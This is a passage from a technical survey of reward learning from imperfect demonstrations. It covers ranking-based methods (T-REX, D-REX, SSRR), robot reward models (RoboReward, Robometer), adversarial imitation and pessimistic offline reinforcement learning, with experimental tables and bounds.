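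Brown, Goo and colleagues replaced the two labels with a full ranking and the known features with a neural network. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), trains the network with the Bradley-Terry loss and then trains a new policy on the finished reward, so its results serve as relearning tests. T-REX also does not need a record of the demonstrators' actions.

For eight Atari games, the researchers recorded 12 episodes from programs at different stages of training and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network. Twelve episodes are too few to train a network directly, so the researchers cut them into short segments and formed 6,000 pairs. They gave each segment the rank of its episode, which made some labels wrong because a good episode can contain poor moments.

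The T-REX policies beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, the policy scored 221 and the best demonstration scored 32. In Hero, the policy scored 0 and the best demonstration scored 13,235. These figures are favourable to T-REX because they come from the best of three training runs.

A policy can score highly even when the learned reward is inaccurate. In Q\*bert, the learned reward poorly predicted the scores of play better than the demonstrations, yet the policy scored 32,346, while the best demonstration scored 800. The policy had found a way to score points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration contained. In Pong, the policy also beat the best demonstration, but the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear win or loss.

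The successes may be partly due to the choice of recordings, which include poor play from early in training. Such play was scarce in McKinney and colleagues' longer runs, where new learners did badly. Brown and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

### When the ranking contains errors

To test the effect of errors, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring trajectories in the ranking for a simulated hopping robot. T-REX still performed well when up to about 15 per cent of pairs were in the wrong order. Swapping neighbours is a mild test because it mostly misorders trajectories of similar quality.

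The T-REX researchers also asked online workers to compare pairs of videos of the Atari demonstrations. Each pair received six judgements. The researchers used the most common answer as the label and dropped pairs where the vote was tied or the most common answer was "Not Sure". The remaining labels were only 63 to 88 per cent accurate, depending on the game. With these labels, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

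The order in which a learner produced the trajectories can also replace human judgement. In the simulated robot tasks, ranking later trajectories above earlier ones gave results comparable to those from the true ranking in most cases. This works if the learner improves over time, even unevenly.

The accuracy of a reward learned from rankings depends on which pairs are misranked as well as how many. In the driving example, swapping the grass and ice shortcuts is harmless when only the road closes, because staying put still ranks above both. But ranking the ice shortcut above staying put sends the learner onto the ice. If all the judges underestimate the danger of ice, asking more judges won't help, and Kim and colleagues proved that estimates from ranked demonstrations can keep a constant error. Even a correct ranking can't separate features that always occur together.

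### The condition for beating the demonstrators

The T-REX experiments showed that a learner could beat its demonstrators but gave no conditions under which it must. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, proved a sufficient condition for a learned reward that is a weighted sum of features, with the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 1. The learner's true return exceeds the demonstrators' average if

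$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(D) \;>\; \varepsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the demonstrators' average shortfall from the best policy. On the right, ε_Φ is the largest difference between the best policy and the learner in any discounted feature total, and ‖ε‖∞ is the learned reward's largest error in any state. The right side is an upper limit on the learner's regret, so the learner must outperform demonstrators whose average shortfall exceeds it.

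If γ is 0.9, the learned reward is wrong by at most 0.05, and each feature total differs by at most 0.5, the right side is 0.5 + 0.1/0.1 = 1.5. At γ = 0.99, with the other figures unchanged, it is 10.5. The better the demonstrators are, the more accurate the reward must be to guarantee an improvement on them.

The theorem also applies to T-REX, because it does not depend on how the algorithm learned the reward. But engineers cannot check its condition from recordings, because the largest error may be in a state that no trajectory visits. The condition also requires the learner's features to be close to those of the best policy, which is much of what engineers hope to achieve.

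Brown, Goo and Niekum proved that a complete ranking of policies never leaves more possible reward weights than knowing only the best policy. They also estimated that each random comparison halves the set of remaining wrong rewards, so seven would remove about 99 per cent of them. Real comparisons overlap more than this estimate assumes. For example, ranking the four routes gives six pairs, but three of them follow from the other three.

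### D-REX and rankings made by adding noise

The same paper introduced D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which makes its own ranking from unranked demonstrations. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrators' actions. It then replaces a growing share of that policy's actions with random ones and ranks the trajectories with less noise above those with more. Finally, it runs T-REX on this ranking. For Atari, the researchers used five noise levels from 2 to 100 per cent and recorded 20 trajectories at each.

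D-REX assumes that the copied policy is better than random behaviour and gets steadily worse as the noise increases. If there are many possible actions and the copied policy makes mistakes on 20 per cent of steps without noise, it makes mistakes on about 60 per cent with 50 per cent noise. The assumption fails for the driver who always takes the ice shortcut and earns −3. Choosing among the four options at random earns −0.63, so noise improves this driver's return and D-REX would rank the trips in the wrong order.

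Even for a driver who always takes the road, this noise doesn't show which of the other options is worst. Random choices lead to all three equally often, so the learned reward gives them equal returns, as the margin rule did for perfect driving. In longer tasks, noise can help rank bad states because some take more random actions to reach than others. But this ranking reflects how easily random actions lead to a state, which may not match how bad the state is.

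Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, using demonstrations from partly trained programs. The best of three D-REX training runs beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. Returns were 77 per cent higher for the hopping robot and 418 per cent higher for HalfCheetah. The table gives the Atari scores, along with those of policies trained on a reward of 1 for every step survived.

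| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

The last column shows how well length works as a proxy for quality. In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, an agent rewarded only for surviving beats the best demonstration, so beating that demonstration is weak evidence that D-REX learned what the demonstrators wanted. The results in Enduro and Seaquest are more convincing, because a player can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing, and such an agent scores almost nothing there.

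D-REX had a related problem during development. Its learned reward often gave a small positive amount for staying alive, and some learners remained at the start screen to collect it. The noisy trajectories had not covered complete inactivity, so the researchers fixed the problem by hand, adding four recordings in which the player did nothing and ranking them last.

### SSRR and the shape of the noise curve

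Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) objected in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. They proved that, for three ranked trajectories, the Bradley-Terry loss places the middle return halfway between the other two. D-REX would therefore fit the same returns whether the noise levels were 0, 50 and 100 per cent or 0, 1 and 100 per cent. In the driving example, if the road's return is fixed at 1 and the ice shortcut's at −3, ranking the grass shortcut between them gives it a return of −1 instead of its true return of −0.5.

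They then measured how performance changes with noise in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks. The curve differed from task to task, but an S-shaped function with four adjustable parameters fitted it closely. The average R², the share of variation that a fit explains, was 0.996 for this function and 0.812 under D-REX's assumption.

Their method, SSRR (Self-Supervised Reward Regression), starts with adversarial IRL, which provides an initial policy and an initial reward. It adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the initial reward and fits an S-shaped curve σ(η) to the scores, where η is the noise level. It then trains a new reward whose total along each trajectory matches the curve:

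$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \hat R(s_t,a_t) - \sigma(\eta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

This loss uses the estimated size of each drop in performance as well as its direction. The estimate depends on the initial reward, which may be inaccurate for behaviour much worse than the demonstrations. The researchers therefore also added noise to the policy during adversarial IRL to train the initial reward on a wider range of states.

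The final rewards had correlations with the true reward of 0.94 for HalfCheetah, 0.94 for the hopping robot and 0.97 for a four-legged robot. The paper's introduction gives 0.854, 0.797 and 0.621 for earlier work. Its detailed results table, which separates the effect of the loss from that of the trajectories, shows that the 0.797 for the hopping robot comes from using D-REX's loss on trajectories generated with adversarial IRL. D-REX as published had a correlation of −0.023 on that task.

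| Task | SSRR loss, noisy adversarial IRL | D-REX loss, noisy adversarial IRL | SSRR loss, copied policy | D-REX as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| Hopping robot | 0.940 | 0.880 | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.970 | 0.199 | 0.649 | 0.621 |

For the hopping robot, the result depended almost entirely on the source of the trajectories. Both losses failed with trajectories from the copied policy and worked with those from noisy adversarial IRL. For the four-legged robot, only the combination of the new loss and the new trajectories worked well.

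New policies trained on the SSRR rewards earned 2.6 to 3.4 times the demonstrators' average return, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 times for D-REX. For each method, Chen and colleagues chose from five attempts the reward that correlated best with the true reward, which is possible only when the true reward is known. They also trained a real robot arm on five recorded table-tennis strokes. The balls that it successfully returned travelled 32 per cent faster than those in the demonstrations.

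*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions whether noise produces a reliable ranking, arguing that performance in more complex tasks may not fall steadily as noise increases.

### Turning successes into failures

Large robot datasets also contain few failures. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million recordings from many laboratories, consists of successful demonstrations. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used it in *RoboReward* to train a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text, to score videos from 1 to 5 on how well the robot followed an instruction.

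They turned successes into failures either by changing the instruction paired with a video or by keeping the instruction and cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if that was the instruction, a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if it is to clean the pot. They also included recordings from RoboArena, which contains real successes and failures from one type of robot, with scores from people.

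The table shows the average error on the five-point scale for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training data | Error on the whole test | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on the artificial failures greatly reduced the overall error, and Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from a single type of robot do not cover enough situations. But most of the test consists of other artificial failures made by the same procedure, though people checked them. On RoboArena, where the failures arose naturally, training on the artificial ones made almost no difference. The training data already included real failures from that robot, so the comparison does not show whether artificial failures help where no real ones exist.

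Robot training provides more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues took a robot-arm policy that already had some skill and trained it further with rewards from a person, from the larger RoboReward model or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robots. Success at moving a toy monkey rose from 5 per cent to 75 per cent with the person's rewards, 50 per cent with RoboReward and 10 per cent with Gemini. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10 per cent to 90, 80 and 45 per cent respectively. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

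### Robometer's comparisons

Robometer, released in March 2026, adds comparisons between trajectories. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, explain that other reward models for robots learn from progress labels, which give each video frame a number from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This suits a successful demonstration, where frame t of T can be labeled t/T. In a failed attempt, progress may rise and fall. If a robot carries a marker to a pen holder and drops it, t/T still gives the last frame a 1, and it isn't obvious what the right number would be. It is much easier to say that a successful attempt was better.

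Robometer is also a vision-language model, and it has two main training objectives. The progress objective is to predict t/T for each frame of a successful demonstration, and the preference objective is to predict which of two videos follows the instruction better. A third, smaller objective is to recognise success.

Some comparisons pair videos that share an instruction but differ in outcome, such as a success and an unlabelled failure. Others pair videos of different tasks, where the one that matches the instruction counts as better and the other gets a progress label of 0. The rest pair a successful video with a copy that runs partly backward, and the progress labels fall during the reversed part. Every training video has eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a sign of quality.

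T-REX trains its reward directly on the ranking. Robometer uses its progress prediction as the reward and makes comparisons with a separate output, so an unlabelled failure affects the reward only through the parts of the network that the two outputs share. Robometer also does not compare unlabelled failures with one another. As in the driving example, comparing failures only with successes does not show which failure is worst.

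Liang and colleagues report a 14 per cent average improvement in rank correlation over the best earlier models, and success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative across several kinds of robot learning. Their method used both new data and a new objective. To separate the effects, the researchers trained one version on progress alone, another with comparisons but no failed attempts, and a third with both comparisons and failed attempts. They measured how well each version ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

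| Training | Correlation with progress in successful videos | Ordering of attempts, new robots and scenes | Ordering of attempts, simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

Comparisons helped even without recorded failures, because the different tasks and reversed videos served as artificial failures. Recorded failures improved the ordering further, but adding them also more than doubled the number of trajectories in the simulated tasks, from 1,709 to 3,638. The first column barely changes, so a test on successful videos alone would not have shown the improvement.

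On the new robots and scenes, more than half of Robometer's advantage over RoboReward came from its training data. RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter model had a τ of 0.50. Robometer had a τ of 0.55 when Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's data and 0.64 when they trained it on its own. The pretrained vision-language model was also essential, since a smaller network with the same objectives had a τ of 0.01.

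The researchers then used both rewards to improve an existing robot policy. Its success rate on one task rose from 20 to 85 per cent with Robometer and to 55 per cent with RoboReward. They attribute the lower result to RoboReward's tendency to give full marks for unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. They also acknowledge that Robometer may misjudge rare failures and failures that depend on things a camera cannot see, such as the firmness of a grip.

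### Failures that training itself produces

An independent test found that Robometer can also reward work on the wrong object. In *CriticHack* (2026), researchers trained robot policies on a drawer task using either Robometer's reward or the true reward. All five training runs with Robometer increased both successes and wrong-object failures, while the true reward increased only successes. On average, the final wrong-object failure rate was 9.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the true reward.

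Across the five runs, of the attempts that had previously failed for reasons other than acting on the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Training on Robometer's reward therefore made the robots more capable but often led them to act on the wrong object. Successes and wrong-object failures also both increased in three runs with RoboReward's larger model.

Both models had trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction, which should have taught them to penalise this mistake. They may have failed to do so because these videos differ from what a learner does while optimising the reward. Robometer's mismatched videos can come from entirely different tasks, and those mismatches are easier to recognise than the wrong object in the right scene. This cannot be the whole explanation, because RoboReward's relabelling keeps the scene fixed and changes only the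 instruction.

Tests of reward models often rely on artificial failures too. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) found that some existing test sets include constructed failures or simulate lost progress by reversing video frames. A reversed video shows a robot neatly undoing its work, whereas real failures include dropping an object or stopping too early. The survey introduces a test set of 1,117 videos of trained policies on a real robot, including natural failures, partial successes and recoveries. In one, a robot sweeps a rag across a table and stops while the stain remains. A reward model that responds to movement, elapsed time or resemblance to successful videos would still give this video a rising score.

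## When can a learner manage with a reward that is accurate only near the demonstrations?

A learner that stays close to what the demonstrators did never encounters the reward's errors elsewhere, so correcting those errors may seem unnecessary. The regret bound supports this view, because its learner term includes only errors in state-action pairs that the learner visits.

A simpler bound leaves out the learned reward altogether. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner's return can differ from the demonstrators' by at most

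$$|J_R(\hat\pi) - J_R(D)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\tfrac12\,\lVert d_{\hat\pi} - d_D\rVert_1.$$

Half the sum of the absolute differences is the share of time that the learner spends differently from the demonstrators. If that share is 5 per cent and γ is 0.99, the learner loses at most 5 out of a possible 100, however wrong the learned reward is, but keeping the share that low is difficult.

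### Updating the reward during training

Adversarial imitation corrects the reward whenever the learner strays. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrators and not from the learner. As in adversarial IRL, the discriminator and the learner train together. One common reward, log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate, equals the following when the discriminator is as good as possible:

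$$\log \frac{d_D(s,a)}{d_\pi(s,a)}$$

A state-action pair that takes up 10 per cent of the demonstrators' time and 1 per cent of the learner's has a reward of log 10, or about 2.3. A pair that the learner visits more often than the demonstrators do has a negative reward. The learner's own visits therefore serve as negative examples, so no one has to record failures in advance.

Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of training as a game:

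$$\min_{\pi}\max_{f}\; J_f(\pi_E) - J_f(\pi)$$

The algorithm repeatedly picks the candidate reward f that most favors the demonstrators' policy π_E over the learner's, then improves the learner under f. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the learner can match the demonstrators even though none of the chosen rewards is accurate, provided the true reward is one of the candidates.

The driving example shows why the last of those rewards may still be useless to anyone else. Suppose the demonstrators always take the road and the current weights are (1, −2, 0), so the learner takes the ice. A maximum-entropy update with a step size of 0.6 lowers the weights on progress and ice, giving (0.4, −2, −0.6). The road now has a learned return of 0.4 and the ice shortcut 0.2. If the learner then picks the option with the highest learned return, it takes the road on every trip, its features match the demonstrators',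 and the updates stop. If the road closes and the reward stays fixed, the learner takes the ice instead of staying put and loses 3 in true return.

In GAIL, the reward falls to 0 once the learner visits every state-action pair as often as the demonstrators do, because the ratio of their visit frequencies is then 1 and its logarithm is 0. For a pair that neither visits, the ratio is undefined and the network's output is arbitrary. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that the generated reward may be unstable and concludes that GAIL does not recover a reward function.

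Adversarial IRL is meant to fix this by splitting the discriminator into a reward that depends only on the state and a shaping term. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it imitated about as well as GAIL and did far better when a learner had to reuse the reward in an environment with different dynamics. But new learners trained on rewards from the same family of methods failed in the maze that Gleave and colleagues used, so the split is not always enough. *Imitating the Imperfect* points out that both GAIL and adversarial IRL assume expert demonstrations. If the recordings include poor driving, a learner that matches them will sometimes drive poorly.

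### Pessimistic values

Adversarial training also makes the learner explore. Wu and colleagues illustrate how much exploration this can require with a branching tree in which the demonstrator turns left at every step and reaches the only leaf with a reward. The learned reward may be correctly high at that leaf but also high at another by mistake. To find the leaves where the learned reward is high, an ordinary learner may have to search the whole tree, which has about a million leaves after 20 steps. After the next update, the mistake may be at a different leaf.

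Adding the demonstrations to the learner's stored experience speeds up the search, but the learner still has to try other paths to discover that they are poor. Wu and colleagues therefore use offline reinforcement learning algorithms, which assign low values to actions outside the data. In one formulation, the algorithm considers the value functions consistent with the recorded steps and chooses the one that rates the learner lowest relative to the recorded behaviour. In the tree, turning right gets the lowest possible value, −1/(1 − γ), so the learner turns left without searching.

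After each round, the method runs the learner in the environment and adds the results to the data, so it does not rely on the demonstrations alone. It also updates the reward to separate the demonstrators from all the learner's past policies. The low values discourage the learner from going where nobody has been, and the learner uses its own recorded mistakes to learn how to recover.

Wu and colleagues counted the rounds a learner needed to reach 90 per cent of the demonstrators' return and stay there for five rounds. Their baseline was soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm without pessimism, which had the demonstrations in its stored experience. Replacing soft actor-critic with conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm, cut the count from 148 to 99 for the hopping robot, from 92 to 48 for HalfCheetah, from 597 to 107 for a two-legged walker and from 113 to 52 for a four-legged robot.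 Of the 16 combinations of four offline algorithms and four tasks, 14 beat the baseline, although each result averages only three or four runs.

The advantage was greatest in a maze, where the pessimistic learner reached 97 per cent of the demonstrators' performance, compared with 74 per cent for behavioural cloning and 21 per cent for soft actor-critic. In a HalfCheetah test where 1 per cent of actions were replaced with random ones, the pessimistic learner reached 107 per cent and soft actor-critic 100 per cent. Behavioural cloning reached only 78 per cent because it had not been trained to recover from random actions. These scores are for policies trained alongside the changing reward, so they show that pessimism makes imitation faster, but not that the final reward could train a new learner.

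### Pessimistic rewards

Pessimism can also go into the reward itself. Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, learn a reward from recordings alone, without comparing them with a learner. For each state-action pair, a network predicts the discounted total of the features that will follow under the demonstrators' behaviour:

$$M(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[M(s',a')]$$

This vector is called a successor representation. The reward is the vector's length, which Azad and colleagues treat as a measure of how often the demonstrators visit the pair. They don't prove that this makes a good reward, and it shares the weakness of treating frequently visited pairs as valuable.

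To stop the network from giving high rewards to unfamiliar behaviour, they add random noise to recorded states and actions and train the reward at each noisy pair to equal the reward at the original multiplied by

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{distance}}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The distance is measured between the features of the noisy and original pairs. At a distance of σ², the target is 37 per cent of the original reward, and at three times that distance it is 5 per cent. In a task where a robot hand moves a ball, a network trained without the noisy pairs gave badly corrupted trajectories almost the same total reward as expert ones. When the noisy pairs were included in training, the total for corrupted trajectories fell steeply.

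Azad and colleagues then gave the learned reward to two offline algorithms. The table shows results for one of them, SparseQL. In the first four tasks, random behaviour scores about 0 and the reference expert 100. The datasets for the last two tasks contain no true rewards.

| Task | Behavioural cloning | SparseQL, true reward | SparseQL, SR-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 109 | 110 | 110 |
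| Two-legged walker | 71 | 84 | 74 |
| Opening a door | 77 | 78 | 104 |
| Hammering a nail | 114 | 71 | 117 |
| Stacking cubes | 51 | – | 71 |
| Turning a tap | 20 | – | 52 |

The learned reward was most useful in the harder manipulation tasks. For the hopping robot, behavioural cloning did about as well without any reward, so that result is only weak evidence about the reward's accuracy.

In the simulated walking and running tasks, Azad and colleagues also compared expert data, data from a medium-quality policy and a combination of the two. On the combined data, learners trained on SR-Reward performed about as well as those trained on the true reward. Adding the medium-quality trajectories raised returns, especially for the two-legged walker, but the researchers suggest that the walker task benefits from larger datasets. The gain may therefore come from the amount of data rather than its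 mixed quality. Their method treats good and bad demonstrations alike, and they acknowledge that bad ones can harm the reward.

The SR-Reward paper also advises against using its reward for a learner that explores. The noisy pairs lie close to the demonstrations, so the reward may be far too high in more distant regions. Here pessimism in the reward works only if the learning algorithm also stays near the data.

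Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, use lower-quality data for a different purpose, which is to learn where actions lead. Their method fits a model of the environment to all the recordings and trains the policy inside it. The reward rises on expert data and falls on the pairs that the policy visits in the model. Their bound on the learner's loss explains the design:

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat d_\pi}[\text{model error}] + 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat d_\pi, \tilde d_E) + 2\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde d_E, d_E)$$

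J is the average true reward per unit of discounted time, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The second term compares the learner's behaviour in the model with the recorded expert behaviour, and the last term measures how well the recordings represent the expert.

The model error is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. At γ = 0.9, an average model error of 1 per cent can cause a loss of 0.18. Poor demonstrators can reduce this error as much as good ones, because the result of an action does not depend on who took it.

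CLARE sets a threshold for model error and removes the reward bonus from expert state-action pairs whose error exceeds it. It spreads the removed weight over all recorded pairs below the threshold, including those that didn't come from the expert. A strict threshold therefore protects the learner from an unreliable model, but makes the reward depend more on how familiar a pair is and less on what the expert did.

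The table shows average returns from datasets of 10,000 steps each.

| Task | All expert | Half expert, half medium | Half expert, half random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 4,991 | 3,613 | 2,874 |
| Hopping robot | 2,605 | 2,135 | 1,892 |
| Four-legged robot | 3,940 | 3,879 | 1,960 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,975 | 4,889 | 1,114 |

Replacing half the expert data with medium-quality data lowered CLARE's score by less than 2 per cent in two tasks and by 18 to 28 per cent in the others. Random data lowered it more, although CLARE still did far better than behavioural cloning, which never scored above 110 on the half-random sets. The total was fixed at 10,000 steps, so the table shows the effect of replacing expert data, not of adding poor data to it.

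Yue and colleagues also trained a learner on the finished reward in the real simulator. They report that it learned well, and more steadily than with the true reward, which they attribute to the penalties on unfamiliar behaviour. This result is evidence that a pessimistic reward can sometimes guide new training, though they do not give final returns.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

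An engineer can instead leave the reward alone and penalise the learner for departing from a reference policy, such as a copy of the demonstrators. The usual penalty is λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In a one-step choice, the best policy under the penalised reward is

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{\hat R(a)/\lambda}.$$

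Suppose the reference is the driver with β = 3, who takes the ice on one trip in 170,000, and the learned reward wrongly deducts nothing for ice. When the penalty for departing from the reference has weight λ = 1, the learner takes the ice on about one trip in 61,000. At λ = 0.1 it does so on 12 per cent of trips, and at λ = 0.05 on nearly all of them. The penalty limits the effect of the error only if it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on the size of the error, which nobody has measured.

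If the reference policy never takes the ice, the learner never does either, for any positive λ. But the learner also never takes the harmless bypass that drivers ignore out of habit. Yue and colleagues add a related penalty when training CLARE's policy and find that it speeds up learning, though they have no theoretical guarantee.

### When almost any reward will do

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much offline reinforcement learning depends on the reward. They replaced every true reward in standard offline datasets with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its own negative, then trained ordinary offline algorithms on the altered data.

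The table shows how many steps simulated robots stayed upright, out of a maximum of 1,000, when trained with a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC. All the trained policies learned from data without the final steps in which the robot falls.

| Dataset | Average in the data | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, random behaviour | 22 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
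| Hopping robot, medium quality | 457 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Two-legged walker, random behaviour | 20 | 189 | 231 | 150 | 215 |
| Two-legged walker, medium quality | 840 | 990 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |

Staying upright is only part of the task, but the policies trained with wrong rewards on the medium-quality data generally also earned good returns under the true reward.

Li and colleagues explain that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm in effect maximises the reward it is given, but only among policies that can stay inside the data indefinitely. A robot about to fall soon reaches states where the recordings end, so the algorithm avoids falling even if falling would earn more reward.

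A wrong reward is harmless if the data cover everything that the best policy does and have what Li and colleagues call a positive bias. Data have a positive bias if, for every reward under consideration, any policy that nearly maximizes that reward while staying within the data is also near-optimal under the true reward. Recordings of an exactly optimal demonstrator meet both conditions, because a policy can stay within the recordings only by following that demonstrator. Poor demonstrations can meet both conditions if bad attempts end early, so that longer recordings are better ones.

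All HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs. On most HalfCheetah datasets, training with wrong rewards gave results no better than the recorded behaviour or a copy of it. On a mixture of medium and expert data, performance fell as the reward became less like the true one, because policies of very different quality could all stay within the data. For the hopping robot and the two-legged walker, learning from datasets that combined several policies also required a better reward.

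Results also varied by algorithm. Conservative Q-learning with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the two-legged walker, except on expert data. For each dataset and reward, Li and colleagues chose the strength of pessimism using the score under the true reward, which an engineer without that reward could not do.

On expert data for the two-legged walker and HalfCheetah, all five algorithms that Li and colleagues tested reached expert-level performance with wrong rewards. So when SR-Reward performs as well as the true reward on such data, that is weak evidence that its learned reward is accurate.

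They also reveal a conflict with learning from mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that an expert who occasionally takes very bad actions can destroy the positive bias, because the data then includes those actions. A driver's rare trips over the ice help reveal its penalty, but they also allow a pessimistic learner to consider driving over it. Kim and colleagues' coverage penalty has the same weakness.

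### Starting from the demonstrators' states

A learner can also begin its practice runs from states that the demonstrators reached, so that it does not need a long search from the usual start to find them. If it starts just before the goal, it soon learns how to finish and can then practise from earlier states. This reduces the time it spends in unfamiliar states but does not eliminate it, because the learner may still leave the demonstrated states during a run. Wu and colleagues note that this is often impractical outside simulators, since it is hard to place a robot in the middle of a backflip.

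Earlier analyses assumed that the learner could copy the demonstrator exactly. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption, because a robot may have different joints from a person or see less of its surroundings. Jia and colleagues proved in 2024 that without some other assumption about the problem's structure, finding a good policy can take a number of trials that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

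The condition that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues propose concerns how much the learner can improve in the states that the demonstrators visit. They compare the largest possible one-step improvement on the current policy with the largest improvement available to the learner, and call the worst gap over all current policies and candidate rewards ε_Π. The learner doesn't have to copy the demonstrator's actions if it has others that help nearly as much. With unlimited demonstrations, the average learned policy falls short of the demonstrator by at most

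$$H\varepsilon_\Pi + H^2\varepsilon + H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}}.$$

H is the number of steps in the task, ε the error in training the policy, |𝓡| the number of candidate rewards and n the number of reward updates. For a 100-step task with ε_Π = 0.05, ε = 0.001, ln|𝓡| = 10 and n = 1,000, the three terms are 5, 10 and 10, out of a maximum return of 100. More training shrinks the last two terms but not the first.

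The demonstrators' states can be poor starting points for practice if the learner can't follow the same route. In one maze experiment, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues blocked the demonstrator's path for the learner. Among the methods that practised in the environment, only the version that started from the states of another policy, which took a route open to the learner, solved the maze. In a larger maze without the block, starting from states in the short demonstrations worked about as well as using all the demonstrations, but starting from states in the long ones failed.

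This gives lower-quality recordings a use that does not depend on judging them. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use such recordings to choose starting states but keep them out of the reward update, where the algorithm would treat poor behaviour as something to imitate. With N expert pairs and M extra ones, their sufficient condition for the extra data to help simplifies to

$$C_B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{K}{N+M}}\right) < 1+\sqrt{\frac{K}{N}}.$$

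C_B is the largest ratio of a pair's frequency in the expert's behaviour to its frequency in the extra data, and K grows with the number of candidate policies and rewards. If K and N are both 100 and M is 9,900, C_B must be below 1.82, so every pair's frequency in the extra data must be at least 55 per cent of the expert's. With 10,000 expert pairs, C_B must be below about 1.03. The guarantee therefore applies mainly when expert data are scarce and the extra data closely resemble them.

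### What the restriction costs

When a learner must stay close to the demonstrators' behaviour, the same bound limits both its losses and its gains. If it may spend only 5 per cent of its time differently from the demonstrators, its return at γ = 0.99 can exceed theirs by at most 5, even if they are mediocre and the learned reward is perfect.

Keeping the learner to behaviour that appears in the data restricts it less than making it match how often the demonstrators did each thing. The hopping robot trained on medium-quality data stayed upright twice as long as the robot in the recordings did on average, because the algorithm could favour the better parts of the data. But a learner kept to behaviour in the data could not have found the trick in Q\*bert that no T-REX demonstration contained.

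Relying on such a reward is harder when conditions change. If the drivers always took the road and the road closes, every remaining option is outside the data, and pessimism doesn't help the learner choose among them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit when a learner cannot copy the demonstrator, because it may need to reach the same goal by a different path.

Wider data relax the restriction, but how accurate the reward must then be depends on what the data add. Suppose the recordings also include staying put and the bypass. When the road closes, a pessimistic learner chooses between those two, and it loses only 1 even if the reward ranks them wrongly. If the recordings also include the ice shortcut, the learner needs an accurate penalty for ice.

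An engineer could remove the dangerous recordings first. Li and colleagues did this on a set of safety tasks, deleting every step that carried a safety cost and then running ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. They report results comparable to specialised methods, with generally low safety costs except in tasks that involved moving in a circle. But their datasets included labels for the unsafe steps, and an engineer who has only demonstrations would need another way to identify those steps.

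## How can coverage be checked and extended?

If a learned reward has to work beyond the demonstrators' usual behaviour, engineers need to find where the data are sparse and fill those gaps. Some checks need only the recorded demonstrations, while others compare the learned reward with a known true reward or with people's judgements.

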